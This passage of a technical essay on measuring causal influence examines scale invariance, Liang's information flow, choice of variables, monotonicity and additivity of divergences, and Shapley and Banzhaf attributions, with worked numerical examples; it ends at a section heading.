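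The result can still depend on the scale if a researcher uses that scale to choose interventions. Suppose they draw X uniformly from its range to avoid relying on observed frequencies. A uniform draw between 1 and 100 exceeds 10 about 91% of the time, but one that is uniform on a logarithmic scale does so only half the time. The two draws can therefore give different amounts of information flow through the same mechanism.

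The entropy of a continuous variable contains only one density, so the effect of changing units doesn't cancel. A position spread evenly over 2 metres has an entropy of log₂ 2 = 1 bit when measured in metres, 7.6 bits in centimetres and −9.0 bits in kilometres. *Maximum Entropy* (2009) describes the physicist Edwin Jaynes's remedy, which is to divide the density by a reference density m(x) that changes with the scale in the same way. According to *Relative entropy, Haar measures and relativistic canonical velocity distributions*, the usual formula for entropy already uses such a reference implicitly.

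Rescaling Y doesn't change the difference H(Y) − H(Y|X), because both terms change by the same amount. But causal information gain subtracts the entropy of Y after an intervention from its entropy before, and the intervention may change the distribution of Y. If one applies the definition to continuous variables, rescaling Y may therefore change the two entropies by different amounts.

For example, a dial could replace the last of the earlier four coins, where X and Y both copy W. The dial settles at random between 1 and 2 if X and Y match, and between 8 and 9 if they differ. The causal information gain from X is −1 bit, as it was with the coin. But if the dial shows the logarithm of its value, the interval from 8 to 9 is only about a sixth as long as the interval from 1 to 2, and the gain becomes +0.26 bits. The information flow from X is zero on both scales.

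Measures based on distances are sensitive to scale because they depend on how far apart observations are. Distance correlation, for example, measures whether observations that are far apart in X are also far apart in Y. *Notes on the interpretation of dependence measures* (Böttcher, 2020) lists its invariances, which include shifts, changes of units and rotations, but not taking logarithms. The "copula" version of distance correlation in effect first replaces each value with its rank, so rescaling that preserves order does not change it.

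| Measure | Change of units | Monotone rescaling | Any relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average causal effect | no | no | no |
| Entropy of a continuous variable | no | no | no |
| Correlation (ignoring its sign) | yes | no | no |
| Distance correlation | yes | no | no |
| Distance correlation of ranks | yes | yes | no |
| Mutual information, information flow, causal strength, channel capacity | yes | yes | yes |

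### What Liang's theorem covers

Liang (2021), in *An overview of the quantitative causality analysis and causal graph reconstruction*, states the theorem that T(2→1), the information flow from component X₂ of a dynamical system to component X₁, is invariant under any nonlinear transformation of the other components, X₃, X₄, …, X_d. Liang (2018), in *Causation and information flow with respect to relative entropy*, claims more broadly that the information flow between components is invariant under nonlinear transformation, and takes this as a sign that it is an intrinsic physical property. *Quantitative causality, causality-guided scientific discovery, and causal machine learning* (2024) repeats the broader claim.

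The theorem is still useful because it lets one describe the rest of the system in any coordinates without changing the flow from X₂ to X₁. Liang considers this promising for dealing with hidden common causes, but the theorem covers only describing a common cause differently, not leaving it out.

Liang's formula for linear systems, T(2→1) = a₁₂ σ₁₂ / σ₁₁, does not depend on the units of the source X₂ or the target X₁. If we multiply X₁ by c and X₂ by k, the coefficient a₁₂ is multiplied by c/k, the covariance by ck and the variance by c², and these factors cancel. The general formula is also unchanged by a smooth one-to-one rescaling of X₁ or X₂ alone, provided that we transform the equations of motion to match. The linear formula is not invariant to nonlinear rescaling, because a linear system is no longer linear once we take the logarithm of one of its variables. An analyst who fits the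 linear formula to data can therefore get different flows from prices and from log prices.

Transformations that mix the source or the target with other components are another matter. Suppose two unconnected ponds contain algae, and A and B are the deviations from the usual amounts:

dA = −A dt + noise

dB = −2B dt + noise

Neither pond affects the other, and both flows are zero. Now someone records the total S = A + B instead of A. No information is lost, since A = S − B. The equation for the total is

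dS = (−S − B) dt + noise

If both noise terms are independent and have unit strength, the variance of A is ½ and that of B is ¼. The covariance of S and B is then ¼ and the variance of S is ¾, so

T(B→S) = −1 × ¼ / ¾ = −⅓

in natural units of information per unit of time. The ponds are the same as before, but one description contains an influence and the other doesn't.

### Which variables are real?

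B affects a total that includes it but doesn't affect A. A measure that was invariant under this kind of mixing would have to give B the same influence on both, so it couldn't satisfy the zero-influence criterion. Mutual information isn't invariant under mixing either. If two normally distributed variables have equal variances and a correlation of 0.8, they have 0.74 bits of mutual information, but their sum and difference are independent and have none.

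*The Inference Framework* (2022) therefore sets apart "split invariant" transformations, which leave the variables unmixed. Mixing variables within one part of the system can be harmless. For example, rotating the axes mixes the coordinates of a particle's position without changing the information that the whole position gives about something else. Mixing is a problem when it combines the part that influences with the part it influences. We can forbid this only if we already know which variables make up each part.

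The philosopher James Woodward makes this dependence explicit in a definition that Eberhardt quotes. Under this definition, x is a direct cause of z relative to a set of variables V if some intervention on x would change z while interventions hold everything else in V fixed. In the pond example, B is not a direct cause of A relative to {A, B}, but B is a direct cause of S relative to {S, B}, even though holding S fixed while changing B means removing algae from the other pond.

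In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes asks how much harder causal inference becomes when someone replaces the variables of a system with an equivalent set. The problem arises in practice in brain imaging, where researchers group thousands of tiny regions into larger ones and may combine regions with different functions. *Green and grue causal variables* extends an earlier result of Spirtes's, which suggests that no set of variables is the correct one, to linear structural equations in general. It then considers whether a preference for simple systems, or for variables we can intervene on, would help us choose a set. In the pond example, both preferences favor {A, B}, because it needs no arrows and an ecologist can add algae to one pond at a time.

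Total cholesterol is a harder case because there is more than one way to intervene on it. It includes HDL, which protects the heart in the usual version of the example, and LDL, which harms it. Suppose each point of LDL adds 2 to a patient's risk score and each point of HDL subtracts 1. Raising total cholesterol by 10 points could then change the score by anything from −10 to +20, even if we lower neither kind. This ambiguity makes total cholesterol unsuitable as a cause in such a study. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* notes that the ambiguity has nothing to do with hidden common causes or random error.

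Theories of causal abstraction study when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. They require that intervening on the detailed system and then summarising the result gives the same answer as summarising first and then intervening on the coarse model. Total cholesterol does not meet this condition, but temperature roughly does, because many different arrangements of molecules have the same effect on a thermometer.

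Philosophers disagree about how far such conditions settle the choice of variables. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that Woodward's account, as formulated, constrains the variables too little to explain why high-level explanations are sometimes best. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* justifies choices by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. This is realistic about scientific practice, but it implies that an influence could change when better instruments become available.

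Woodward later stopped defining the most general notion of cause relative to a set of variables. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) objects to this change because the theory is supposed to serve people who want to manipulate things. For a numerical measure, the relativity seems hard to avoid. Even if it is an objective fact that B affects S, the measured influence depends on what we hold fixed and what we count as the target.

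### Splitting and merging

Merging values usually destroys information, so we shouldn't expect it to leave a measure unchanged. *Stochastic thermodynamics* (2007) makes the same point about entropy, which does and should change when one averages over some of a system's variables. It is more reasonable to require that distinctions with no causal significance not affect the measure.

Suppose a second coin copies the first perfectly, and someone begins to record two shades of heads, which have the same effect. Mutual information is unchanged, because once we know that the first coin shows heads, its shade adds no information about the second coin. Channel capacity stays at 1 bit. But if we choose each of the three labels equally often, heads comes up two thirds of the time, and the information flow drops from the 1 bit it had with two labels to 0.918 bits.

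Causal strength has a similar problem when we split a whole variable. Suppose X is a pair of coins that always match, and Y copies both. If we treat the pair as one variable, cutting its arrow gives Y a random matching pair, so the strength is 1 bit. If we draw a separate arrow from each coin and cut both, Y gets an independent random copy of each coin. Y then shows any of four combinations with equal probability, and the joint strength is 2 bits. The two descriptions differ only in how many arrows we drew. Janzing and colleagues have good reason to use independent copies, as the matching light switches showed, but this choice makes causal strength depend on how finely we divide the causes.

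*A general theory to estimate Information transfer in nonlinear systems* (Pires, Docquier and Vannitsem, 2023) extends Liang's flow to groups of sources. The flow from a group is the sum of the flows from its members plus "synergetic" terms, which arise only in nonlinear systems. Merging sources therefore leaves the total flow unchanged in a linear system, but in a nonlinear one we have to add the synergetic terms.

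For one simple kind of splitting, a requirement of consistency is enough to determine the measure. Cheng (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking*, considers systems that rank items, such as products in an online shop, by a weighted sum of factors. The gap between two items' scores is the sum of one contribution from each factor. Cheng ignores the signs, calls the size a of each contribution its "effort", and asks what share of the influence each factor should get. The shares must add up to 1. And if we split one factor's effort into two pieces, they must divide that factor's share in proportion to their size and leave the other shares alone. Cheng proves that only one rule does this:

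share of factor f = a_f / (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d)

The proof starts with a single factor that has all the effort, so its share is 1. We split off a₁, then a₂, and so on. Each split fixes the shares of the pieces, so every share is determined at the end.

In Cheng's example, two factors contribute 3 and −2, so their shares by absolute value are 60% and 40%. If we split the 3 into 1 and 2, the second factor keeps its 40%. Under a rule based on squares, its share would rise from 31% to 44%, even though its contribution is still −2.

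The theorem covers only splits in which two nonnegative efforts add up to the original one. Suppose instead that the contribution of 3 consists of 5 and −2. The efforts are then 5 and 2 for the first factor and 2 for the second, so the first factor's share rises from 60% to 78%. The theorem also does not apply if we replace each score by its exponential, because the score is then no longer a sum of contributions, although the ranking stays the same. Cheng claims no causal interpretation for the shares, which measure influence within a formula. The result suggests that consistency under splitting is a strong requirement once we have agreed on what we are splitting.

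### The case against full invariance

The two actions on bacteria also show a drawback of invariance. If we relabel 1 as 100 and 10 as 200, the first action turns into the second. This relabelling preserves order, so any measure that is invariant under monotone rescaling must give both actions the same value. For example, if a coin toss decides whether to take the action, the mutual information between the coin and the outcome is 1 bit in both cases. We therefore can't use such a measure to decide whether the raw numbers or the logarithms gave the right ranking.

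A switch that turns on a lamp and a switch that opens a dam each have two positions and two outcomes, so each can transmit 1 bit, even if opening the dam would flood a village. A measure of information is supposed to give both the same value. But people who ask how much influence someone has often want to know how large or important the change was, and they need the labels of the outcomes to judge that.

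The choice of scale sometimes matters. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 death to 10 counts as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. Anyone counting deaths should want a measure that distinguishes the two. Converting metres to feet, however, makes no meaningful difference.

*Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism* (2014) requires rankings of probability distributions to be coordinate invariant, because "the system of coordinates carries no information". But it adds that we may have explicit reasons to prefer some coordinates. Read this way, invariance is a default that applies only when we know nothing about the scale. Böttcher gives an intermediate case. For particles in space, it seems natural to require invariance under shifts, rotations and changes of scale, but there is no need to require it when the axes are bent.

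Full invariance also conflicts with weak continuity, the requirement that distributions which are nearly indistinguishable at finite resolution receive nearly equal values. There is therefore good reason to require only as much invariance as the purpose needs. Independence of units is the least controversial requirement, but it leaves open how to compare a change in metres with a change in lives. That comparison needs a common scale, which a utility function could supply, although its own unit is arbitrary.

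## Monotonicity and additivity

Even with an agreed scale, we would like amounts of influence to behave like other amounts. Monotonicity requires that adding something, such as another cause, never lowers the total, and additivity requires that the sizes of unrelated effects sum. Each term covers several claims, and a measure can satisfy one but violate another. For example, Young's monotonicity axiom is about one cause's share of a joint effect, while strict monotonicity in expected utility is about an agent's goals.

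### More links and stronger links

No reasonable measure of total influence can satisfy the simplest monotonicity claim, that an extra causal link never lowers influence. In the earlier example with four coins, W determines Z when X copies W and Y always shows tails. If Y also copies W, W has no effect on Z. Adding the link from W to Y therefore removes W's influence on Z, so any measure that is zero where there is no effect must fall.

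It seems safer to require that strengthening a link never lower its value, but we first need to know what makes a link stronger. Less noise is the obvious answer. Ansari and Fuchs consider the model

Y = f(X) + σε

where ε is noise and σ sets its scale. They expect a measure of dependence to fall as σ grows, and they verify their own ranking in models of this kind. Mutual information can do the opposite when the noise takes separate values. Let X and ε each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let f(X) = X. With σ = 1, the result Y = 1 can arise in two ways, and the mutual information is 0.5 bits. With σ = 2, the four combinations give four different results, so Y reveals X completely and the mutual information is 1 bit.

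The statistician David Blackwell had a better definition. One link is at least as informative as another if we can imitate the second by adding noise to the output of the first. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every decision-maker would do at least as well with the first link's output, whatever the decision. A link from a cause with two values amounts to two distributions of Y, one for each setting of the cause. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2019) studies such pairs.

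Many links are not comparable in this sense. Mu and colleagues give an example from Azrieli. One telephone line transmits X perfectly half the time and otherwise delivers a blank. A second line always delivers a value, which is wrong one time in ten. Someone who must guess a fair X is right 75% of the time with the first line and 90% with the second. But someone who will act only when certain of X needs the first line, because the second never provides certainty.

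Any measure that gives each line a single number must still rank the two. With a fair X, mutual information is 0.5 bits for the first line and 0.531 for the second. If we send the same X twice over each line, the totals are 0.75 and 0.742 bits, and the ranking reverses. Monotonicity can therefore determine the order only for comparable links. Mu and colleagues determine when one link is more informative than another after enough repetitions, apart from some borderline cases.

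### Processing a signal

According to the data-processing inequality, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

To prove this, we split the information that Y and Z together provide about X in two ways:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Once we know Y, Z adds nothing about X, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0. Therefore I(X;Y) equals I(X;Z) plus I(X;Y|Z), which is never negative. For example, if Y copies a fair coin X with a 10% error rate and Z copies Y with the same error rate, Z differs from X 18% of the time. The information about X falls from 0.531 bits in Y to 0.320 bits in Z.

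The data processing inequality also holds for information flow, because the same proof applies after we intervene to set X. It holds for channel capacity too, because it holds for every distribution of X. Processing the outcomes of two distributions in the same way also cannot increase the KL divergence between them, so causal strength never increases when we record the effect less precisely.

The inequality is useful in practice for schemes that pay people for information. Kong (2026), in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality*, considers payments based on how strongly people's reports depend on each other. The inequality ensures that nobody can raise their expected payment by scrambling their own report. Mutual information satisfies the inequality, but Kong points out that it has no unbiased estimator, meaning one that gives the right value on average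 from a finite sample.

The average causal effect violates the data-processing inequality, since an amplifier that multiplies Y by ten also multiplies the effect by ten. This is not necessarily a fault. Mu and colleagues note that a divergence that satisfies the inequality must be invariant under relabelling. Neither the relabelling nor its reversal can raise the value, so the value must stay the same. The case against requiring full invariance is therefore also a case against requiring the inequality. The inequality is a suitable requirement for measuring how much of a signal survives, but a poor one for measuring how much damage the signal does.

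### Adding a source

Ansari and Fuchs use the name "information monotonicity" for the requirement that Y depend at least as strongly on X and Z together as on X alone. Under a second axiom, the two dependences are equally strong exactly when Z provides no further information about Y once X is known.

These axioms imply a data-processing inequality. Suppose Z affects Y only through X, or is a processed version of X. Y depends on Z no more strongly than on the pair (X, Z). Once we know X, Z adds no information about Y, so Y depends on the pair as strongly as on X alone. Y therefore depends on Z no more strongly than on X.

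Mutual information satisfies information monotonicity because

I(X,Z;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X)

and the last term is never negative. Interventions can spoil this. Take the hallway light Y, which is on exactly when switches X and Z differ. Let X copy Z, and let Z be down a quarter of the time. If we set X by hand, the light is on a quarter of the time with X up and three quarters of the time with X down, so the information flow from X is 0.143 bits. The information flow from both switches is zero. To calculate it, we set the switches to each pair of positions as often as that pair normally occurs, and since they normally match, the light stays off. Information flow therefore violates information monotonicity.

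Channel capacity can violate monotonicity too, if we leave out a common cause. We add a third switch W, which is up half the time, and let each of the three switches reverse the light. Z copies W, so their effects cancel and X alone controls the light, with a capacity of 1 bit. If we also control Z but cannot see W, Z no longer cancels W, so the light is on half the time whatever we do and the capacity is zero.

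*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) proves monotonicity for an interventional measure called MACE. The proof is short because MACE takes a maximum over the elements of a set of causes, and enlarging a set can't lower its maximum.

For causal strength, Janzing and colleagues ask whether cutting more arrows always counts for at least as much. Their Theorem 5 lists what they can prove about the joint strength C(S) of a set of arrows S:

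- (a) Additivity over targets: C(S) is the sum of the strengths of the subsets of S that point to each target.
- (b) Locality: each term in that sum depends only on the target's mechanism and the joint distribution of its parents.
- (c) Monotonicity: if S₁ is part of S₂ and all the arrows point to one target, then C(S₁) ≤ C(S₂), provided that the sources in S₁ are independent of each other and of the target's other parents.
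- (d) Heredity: if a set has zero strength, so does every part of it.

To prove (c), Janzing and colleagues show that the strengths add up like the squared sides of a right-angled triangle. Under the stated condition,

C(S₂) = C(S₁) + D(P₁||P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the joint distributions of the target and its parents after cutting S₁ and S₂. The divergence is never negative, so the larger set is at least as strong.

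Bastian Steudel found a counterexample for dependent sources. It uses the same two switches, with X = Z, Y = X XOR Z and P(Z=0) = ¼, where 0 means down. Normally the light is always off. If we cut the wire from X and feed the loose end a random copy, the light stays off with probability ¾ when Z is up and ¼ when Z is down. The strength of the arrow is

C(X→Y) = ¾ log₂(1/¾) + ¼ log₂(1/¼) = 0.811 bits

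If we cut both wires, two independent copies decide whether the light comes on. They match with probability (¾)² + (¼)² = 0.625, so

C({X→Y, Z→Y}) = log₂(1/0.625) = 0.678 bits

Cutting both wires causes 0.133 bits less disruption than cutting only the first. The light stays off 62.5% of the time in both cases, but after the single cut its errors are much more common when Z is down. Because the measure uses a logarithm, uneven errors count as more disruption, and the second cut makes them even.

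The original paper contains two slips that could confuse readers. It names the arrows in the counterexample as Z → X and X → Y, but the formulas match the two arrows into Y. The named arrows have different targets, so their strengths would add by part (a). The paper's verbal explanation of part (c) also reverses the inequality.

This is a defect if causal strength is supposed to measure damage, because it is hard to see why more disruption should ever count for less. It matters less if the aim is to find arrows that we can leave out, because that requires only part (d), which also holds for dependent sources.

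### Separate systems

The plainest form of additivity concerns systems that have nothing to do with each other. If P₁ and Q₁ describe one system before and after a change, and P₂ and Q₂ describe an unrelated one, KL divergence satisfies

D(P₁×P₂||Q₁×Q₂) = D(P₁||Q₁) + D(P₂||Q₂)

This holds because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Another common way to compare distributions is total variation, the largest difference in probability that they assign to any event:

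TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation satisfies the data-processing inequality but isn't additive. Suppose someone turns a bit that was always 0 into a fair coin. The KL divergence, with the original distribution first, is log₂(1/½) = 1 bit (it is infinite in the other order), and the total variation is ½(½ + ½) = 0.5. If they do the same to a second, independent bit, the KL divergence for the pair doubles to 2 bits, but the total variation rises only to ½(¾ + ¼ + ¼ + ¼) = 0.75.

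| Change | KL, once | KL, twice | TV, once | TV, twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bit becomes a fair coin | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Coin goes from 75% heads to 25% | 0.792 bits | 1.585 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, changing another coin doesn't raise the total variation. No conversion of the scale could make total variation additive, because both changes score 0.5 on their own but score differently when repeated, so the total depends on more than the scores of the parts.

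Additivity and data processing together are surprisingly restrictive. They leave little apart from the Rényi divergences, a family with one member for each positive number t:

Rₜ(P||Q) = (1/(t−1)) log₂ Σ P(x)ᵗ Q(x)¹⁻ᵗ

As t approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order t becomes KL divergence. Larger values of t give more weight to outcomes that are much more probable under P than under Q. Mu and colleagues prove that every additive divergence that satisfies the data-processing inequality is a weighted combination of Rényi divergences in one or both directions, or a limit of such combinations. Their only other assumption is that the divergence is finite when the ratio between the two probabilities has an upper bound and a positive lower bound.

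Other researchers treat the two properties as basic. *Entropy and relative entropy from information-theoretic principles* (2020) defines a relative entropy as any divergence that has both, with a fixed unit, and *Information from coincidences* (2026) argues that the result gives Rényi divergences a privileged status. The result does not determine t. Janzing and colleagues fix t with postulate P1, which requires the measure to equal mutual information when X → Y is the whole graph.

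### Why an additive measure has no upper limit

Many people would like a score between 0 and 1, because it is easy to read. Ansari and Fuchs discuss several measures of dependence where 0 means independence and 1 means that X completely determines Y. No measure M of this kind can also be additive over independent copies, unless it is zero everywhere. Suppose M gives some system a positive value m. By additivity, n independent copies of the system have the value

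M(n copies) = n × m

which exceeds 1 as soon as n is greater than 1/m. If one copy scores 0.01, then 101 copies score 1.01.

The conflict arises because one scale measures how completely the cause determines the effect, and the other measures how much is determined in total. If one coin perfectly copies another, or a thousand coins copy a thousand others, the cause determines the effect completely. A scale on which 1 means complete determination must therefore assign 1 to both cases, while an additive measure assigns them 1 bit and 1,000 bits. Someone who wants to know how much control an agent has over a given machine may prefer the first scale, but someone comparing an agent that controls one machine with an agent that controls a thousand needs the second.

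We can sometimes keep most of the benefits of both additivity and a bounded score. Linfoot's measure is an increasing function of mutual information, so it ranks all systems in the same order as mutual information does. It is 0.72 for a coin that copies another with a 10% error rate, and 0.88 for two independent pairs of such coins. We can add the mutual information of independent pairs in bits and convert the total to Linfoot's measure at the end. The bounded score is then only for display, and differences near the top of its range are hard to see.

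### Several targets

Causal strength is additive over targets, even when they are closely connected (Theorem 5, part a). This depends on putting the actual distribution first in the KL divergence. Each target's term is then weighted by how often its parents' values actually occur, and cutting arrows elsewhere doesn't change that. Janzing and colleagues point out that additivity fails if the distribution after the cut comes first.

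In their broadcasting example, a source X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and n receivers each copy it. Each arrow alone has a strength of 1 bit, so together they have a strength of n bits. A station that broadcasts one yes-or-no answer to a million listeners therefore exerts a million bits of influence, although the answer contains only one bit. Information flow from the station to all the listeners together is 1 bit.

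The station certainly affects more people than someone who whispers the answer to a friend, so counting each listener, for a total of a million, seems reasonable for measuring how many people it could mislead. But the station has just 1 bit of control, because it can only choose whether everyone hears yes or everyone hears no.

As with the pair of matching coins, the larger number depends on how finely we divide the variables. If we treat all the listeners as one variable, P1 gives the single arrow a strength of 1 bit. Additivity over connected targets therefore conflicts with P1 unless we forbid merging targets. Additivity also implies that someone who saves a one-bit message in a thousand identical files exerts a thousand bits of influence on the disk, which is absurd when the copies don't matter.

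The word "separate" is too broad, because a thousand files with the same content are separate places to store information but not independent systems. It seems better to require additivity only for independent systems, and to count listeners individually when there is a reason to care about each of them.

### Additivity over time

Additivity over time raises a similar problem, because the same variable at two moments counts as two targets. For the two coins that copy each other perfectly, causal strength increases by another bit at each step, although no new information enters the system.

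Liang's information flow is a rate, so we obtain the total over a period by adding it up:

total flow = ∫ T(2→1) dt

The total flow over two successive periods is automatically the sum of their separate totals, but it need not grow with time because the rate can be negative. *Quantum Liang Information Flow as Causation Quantifier* (Yi and Bose, 2022) extends Liang's method to qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. When Yi and Bose added a strong link between two of the four sources in a five-qubit network, the total flow from each of those two to the target later became negative, meaning that their presence had reduced the target's uncertainty.

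Yi and Bose also found that a total can rank influences differently from a rate. They simulated two qubits in a shared environment, with one coupled to it ten times as strongly as the other. The flow from the weakly coupled qubit peaked higher, but the strongly coupled qubit had the larger total in the long run. Anyone who uses such a measure must therefore choose a period, and the choice can decide which part counts as more influential.

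### Several sources of one effect

Additivity over sources fails in both directions. Janzing and colleagues give the example of an error-correcting code. A sender transmits the same bit over 2k + 1 links, and the receiver goes by the majority. Cutting any k links has no effect, because the other k + 1 still agree with the sender. Take three links and a sender whose bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

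- Cutting one link changes nothing, so its strength is zero.
- Cutting two leaves the receiver right three times in four, so their joint strength is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits.
- Cutting all three leaves the receiver guessing, so their joint strength is 1 bit.

The individual strengths sum to zero, although the three links together determine what the receiver believes. Removing every arrow with zero strength would disconnect the receiver. Janzing and colleagues conclude that we need to consider cutting many arrows at once. Yi and Bose found a milder case with two qubits that act on a third. At early times, the joint flow exceeds the sum of the separate flows.

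In the hallway light example, additivity fails in the opposite direction. When each switch is up half the time, cutting either wire alone gives a strength of 1 bit, and cutting both also gives 1 bit, so the individual strengths sum to twice the joint strength. No constant factor can correct both examples, because the sum is too small for the code and too large for the light.

One response is to measure the overlap between sources explicitly. In 2010, Williams and Beer proposed partial information decomposition, which splits the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts:

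I(X,Z;Y) = redundancy + unique to X + unique to Z + synergy

Redundancy is the information that either source would provide alone, as when two letters contain the same message. Synergy is the information that they provide only together, as when one letter contains a coded message and the other contains the key. The parts add up to the total by construction, but ordinary information theory doesn't determine their sizes, so the decomposition also needs a definition of redundancy.

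Monotonicity and additivity also conflict in measures of redundancy. Adding a source should never increase redundancy, because a larger group can't have more in common. One might also want a chain rule, under which the redundancy about a two-part target equals the redundancy about the first part plus the redundancy about the second given the first. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) prove in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* that no measure satisfies both requirements if the order of the sources doesn't matter and the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target. They count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best.

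The ordinary chain rule for mutual information avoids this by adding sources one at a time. Its terms always sum to the joint information, but each term depends on the order. In the code with three links, whichever link we count first receives the whole bit and the others receive nothing. For the two independent switches, the first receives nothing and the second receives the whole bit. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that causal strength satisfies all of Janzing and colleagues' postulates but still fails to attribute influence to the individual causes.

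## Dividing a joint effect among several causes

The postulates for causal strength don't determine how to divide the joint strength of a set of arrows among its members, and adding the arrows one at a time gives shares that depend on the order. Definite shares require further axioms about what makes a division fair.

### The Shapley axioms

Game theorists met this problem first. In a cooperative game, a function v gives the value v(S) that each coalition S of players can achieve without the others, and v is zero for the empty coalition. A player's contribution to S is the increase in value when that player joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley looked for a rule that gives each player i a share φᵢ and satisfies four axioms:

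- Efficiency: the shares sum to the value of all the players together.
- Symmetry: two players who contribute equally to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who contributes nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if we add the values of two games, coalition by coalition, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

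Exactly one rule satisfies all four. For n players it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), over every coalition S without i

The fraction is the probability that the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i when the players arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average contribution over all orders.

To apply it to the error-correcting code with three links, let v be the joint strength of a set of arrows. The first link we cut contributes 0 bits, the second 0.415 and the third 0.585. Each link is equally likely to come first, second or third, so each gets the average of these contributions, a third of a bit. For the two independent light switches, the first cut contributes 1 bit and the second nothing, so each switch gets half a bit.

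The reason for the uniqueness is fairly simple. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, prove the standard result that any linear rule that gives null players nothing is a weighted sum of a player's contributions. (Linearity is additivity plus the requirement that doubling all values doubles all shares.) By symmetry, the weight depends only on the size of the coalition, so we can write p₀, p₁ and so on. Now take a coalition T of t players that doesn't include everyone. Its value v(T) raises the share of each member with weight p₍t−1₎ and lowers the share of each outsider with weight p₍t₎. By efficiency, the total can't depend on v(T), so

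t · p₍t−1₎ = (n − t) · p₍t₎

Efficiency also requires n · p₍n−1₎ = 1. With three players, this gives p₂ = ⅓, p₁ = ⅙ and p₀ = ⅓, which are Shapley's weights.

### Young's theorem

Additivity is the hardest of the four axioms to justify. It makes sense when the values are, for example, the expected dollar costs of two separate projects. But *Feature Importance* (2023), which discusses Shapley values for the inputs of statistical models, argues that there is no clear reason to expect importance to be additive when the inputs interact. It also argues that a Shapley value of 7.2 has no clear meaning beyond being larger than a value of 5.

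In 1985, the game theorist H. Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, so additivity isn't needed to single it out. Strong monotonicity means that if a player contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, the player's share in the first game must be at least as large.

The null player axiom then follows. In a game where every coalition is worth zero, efficiency and symmetry give every player a share of zero. A null player in any other game contributes zero to every coalition, just as it would in this game, so strong monotonicity requires its share to be zero there too.

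Strong monotonicity requires that a cause's share of the credit not fall if its contribution grows in every context. This is a natural requirement, but the axiom also implies that a cause's share depends only on its own contributions, which is more debatable. Dividing the total in proportion to what each cause could do alone violates the axiom, because each cause's share then depends on the solo effects of the others.

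### Two measures of voting power

Suppose A has two votes, B and C have one vote each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. A coalition is worth 1 if it can pass the motion and 0 if it can't. A and B can pass it, and so can A and C, but B and C together can't.

The players can arrive in six orders. A casts the decisive vote in the four orders where A comes second or third. If A comes first, the next player is decisive, which is B in one order and C in the other. The Shapley values of A, B and C are therefore ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙.

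The Banzhaf index gives every coalition of the other players the same weight:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

A is decisive when added to B, to C, or to both, but not when alone, so A's index is ¾. B and C are each decisive only when added to A alone, so each has an index of ¼. The three indices sum to 1¼.

The total exceeds 1 because two votes can be decisive at once. If A and B vote yes and C votes no, A and B could each defeat the motion by changing sides. The Banzhaf index is the probability that a player's vote decides the outcome when everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. It therefore equals the average causal effect of that vote on the outcome. For A, this effect is ¾, because the motion passes with probability ¾ if we set A's vote to yes and never passes if we set it to no.

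The Shapley value can also be interpreted as the probability that a voter is decisive, but for voters whose opinions are related. Suppose A and C each vote yes with probability p, where p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. B is decisive if A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability p(1 − p), and this averages ⅙ over all p.

If passing the motion earns a prize, the Shapley value gives a way to divide it among the voters. The Banzhaf index measures how much difference one vote makes, and there is no reason for these differences to sum to 1.

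Both rules satisfy linearity, symmetry and the null player axiom. Instead of efficiency, the Banzhaf index satisfies a merger requirement, under which the index of two players who agree always to act as one must equal the sum of their separate indices. If B and C merge, A and the merged player each need the other, so the merged player has an index of ½, the sum of B's ¼ and C's ¼. The Shapley value fails this requirement because the merged player's value is also ½, but B's and C's separate values add up to only ⅓.

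The merger requirement determines the weights, as efficiency does for the Shapley value. Once i and j merge, they can only join a coalition together, so for any coalition S containing neither of them, the value v(S ∪ {i}) must cancel when we add their shares. This value has weight pₛ in i's share and −pₛ₊₁ in j's, where s is the size of S, so pₛ = pₛ₊₁. All coalitions therefore get the same weight, which must be 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ if we also require that a lone player gets everything.

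We can rescale the Banzhaf indices to sum to 1, which gives ⅗, ⅕ and ⅕ in this vote. But rescaling violates strong monotonicity. Suppose B also adds 1 to the value of any coalition it joins. A's contributions haven't changed, but A's rescaled share rises from ⅗ to ⅔ because the total to be divided is now 2.

Both rules also count coalitions that could never form. Pitz and Ferraz therefore weight each coalition by its "cohesion", a measure of how feasible it is, and use the German and French parliaments as examples. If A and B refuse to cooperate in our vote, their version of the Banzhaf index gives A ½, B nothing and C ⅓. Causal models have a similar problem when some combinations of interventions are impossible, such as removing a patient's pancreas while leaving their insulin production unchanged.

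### Causal contributions

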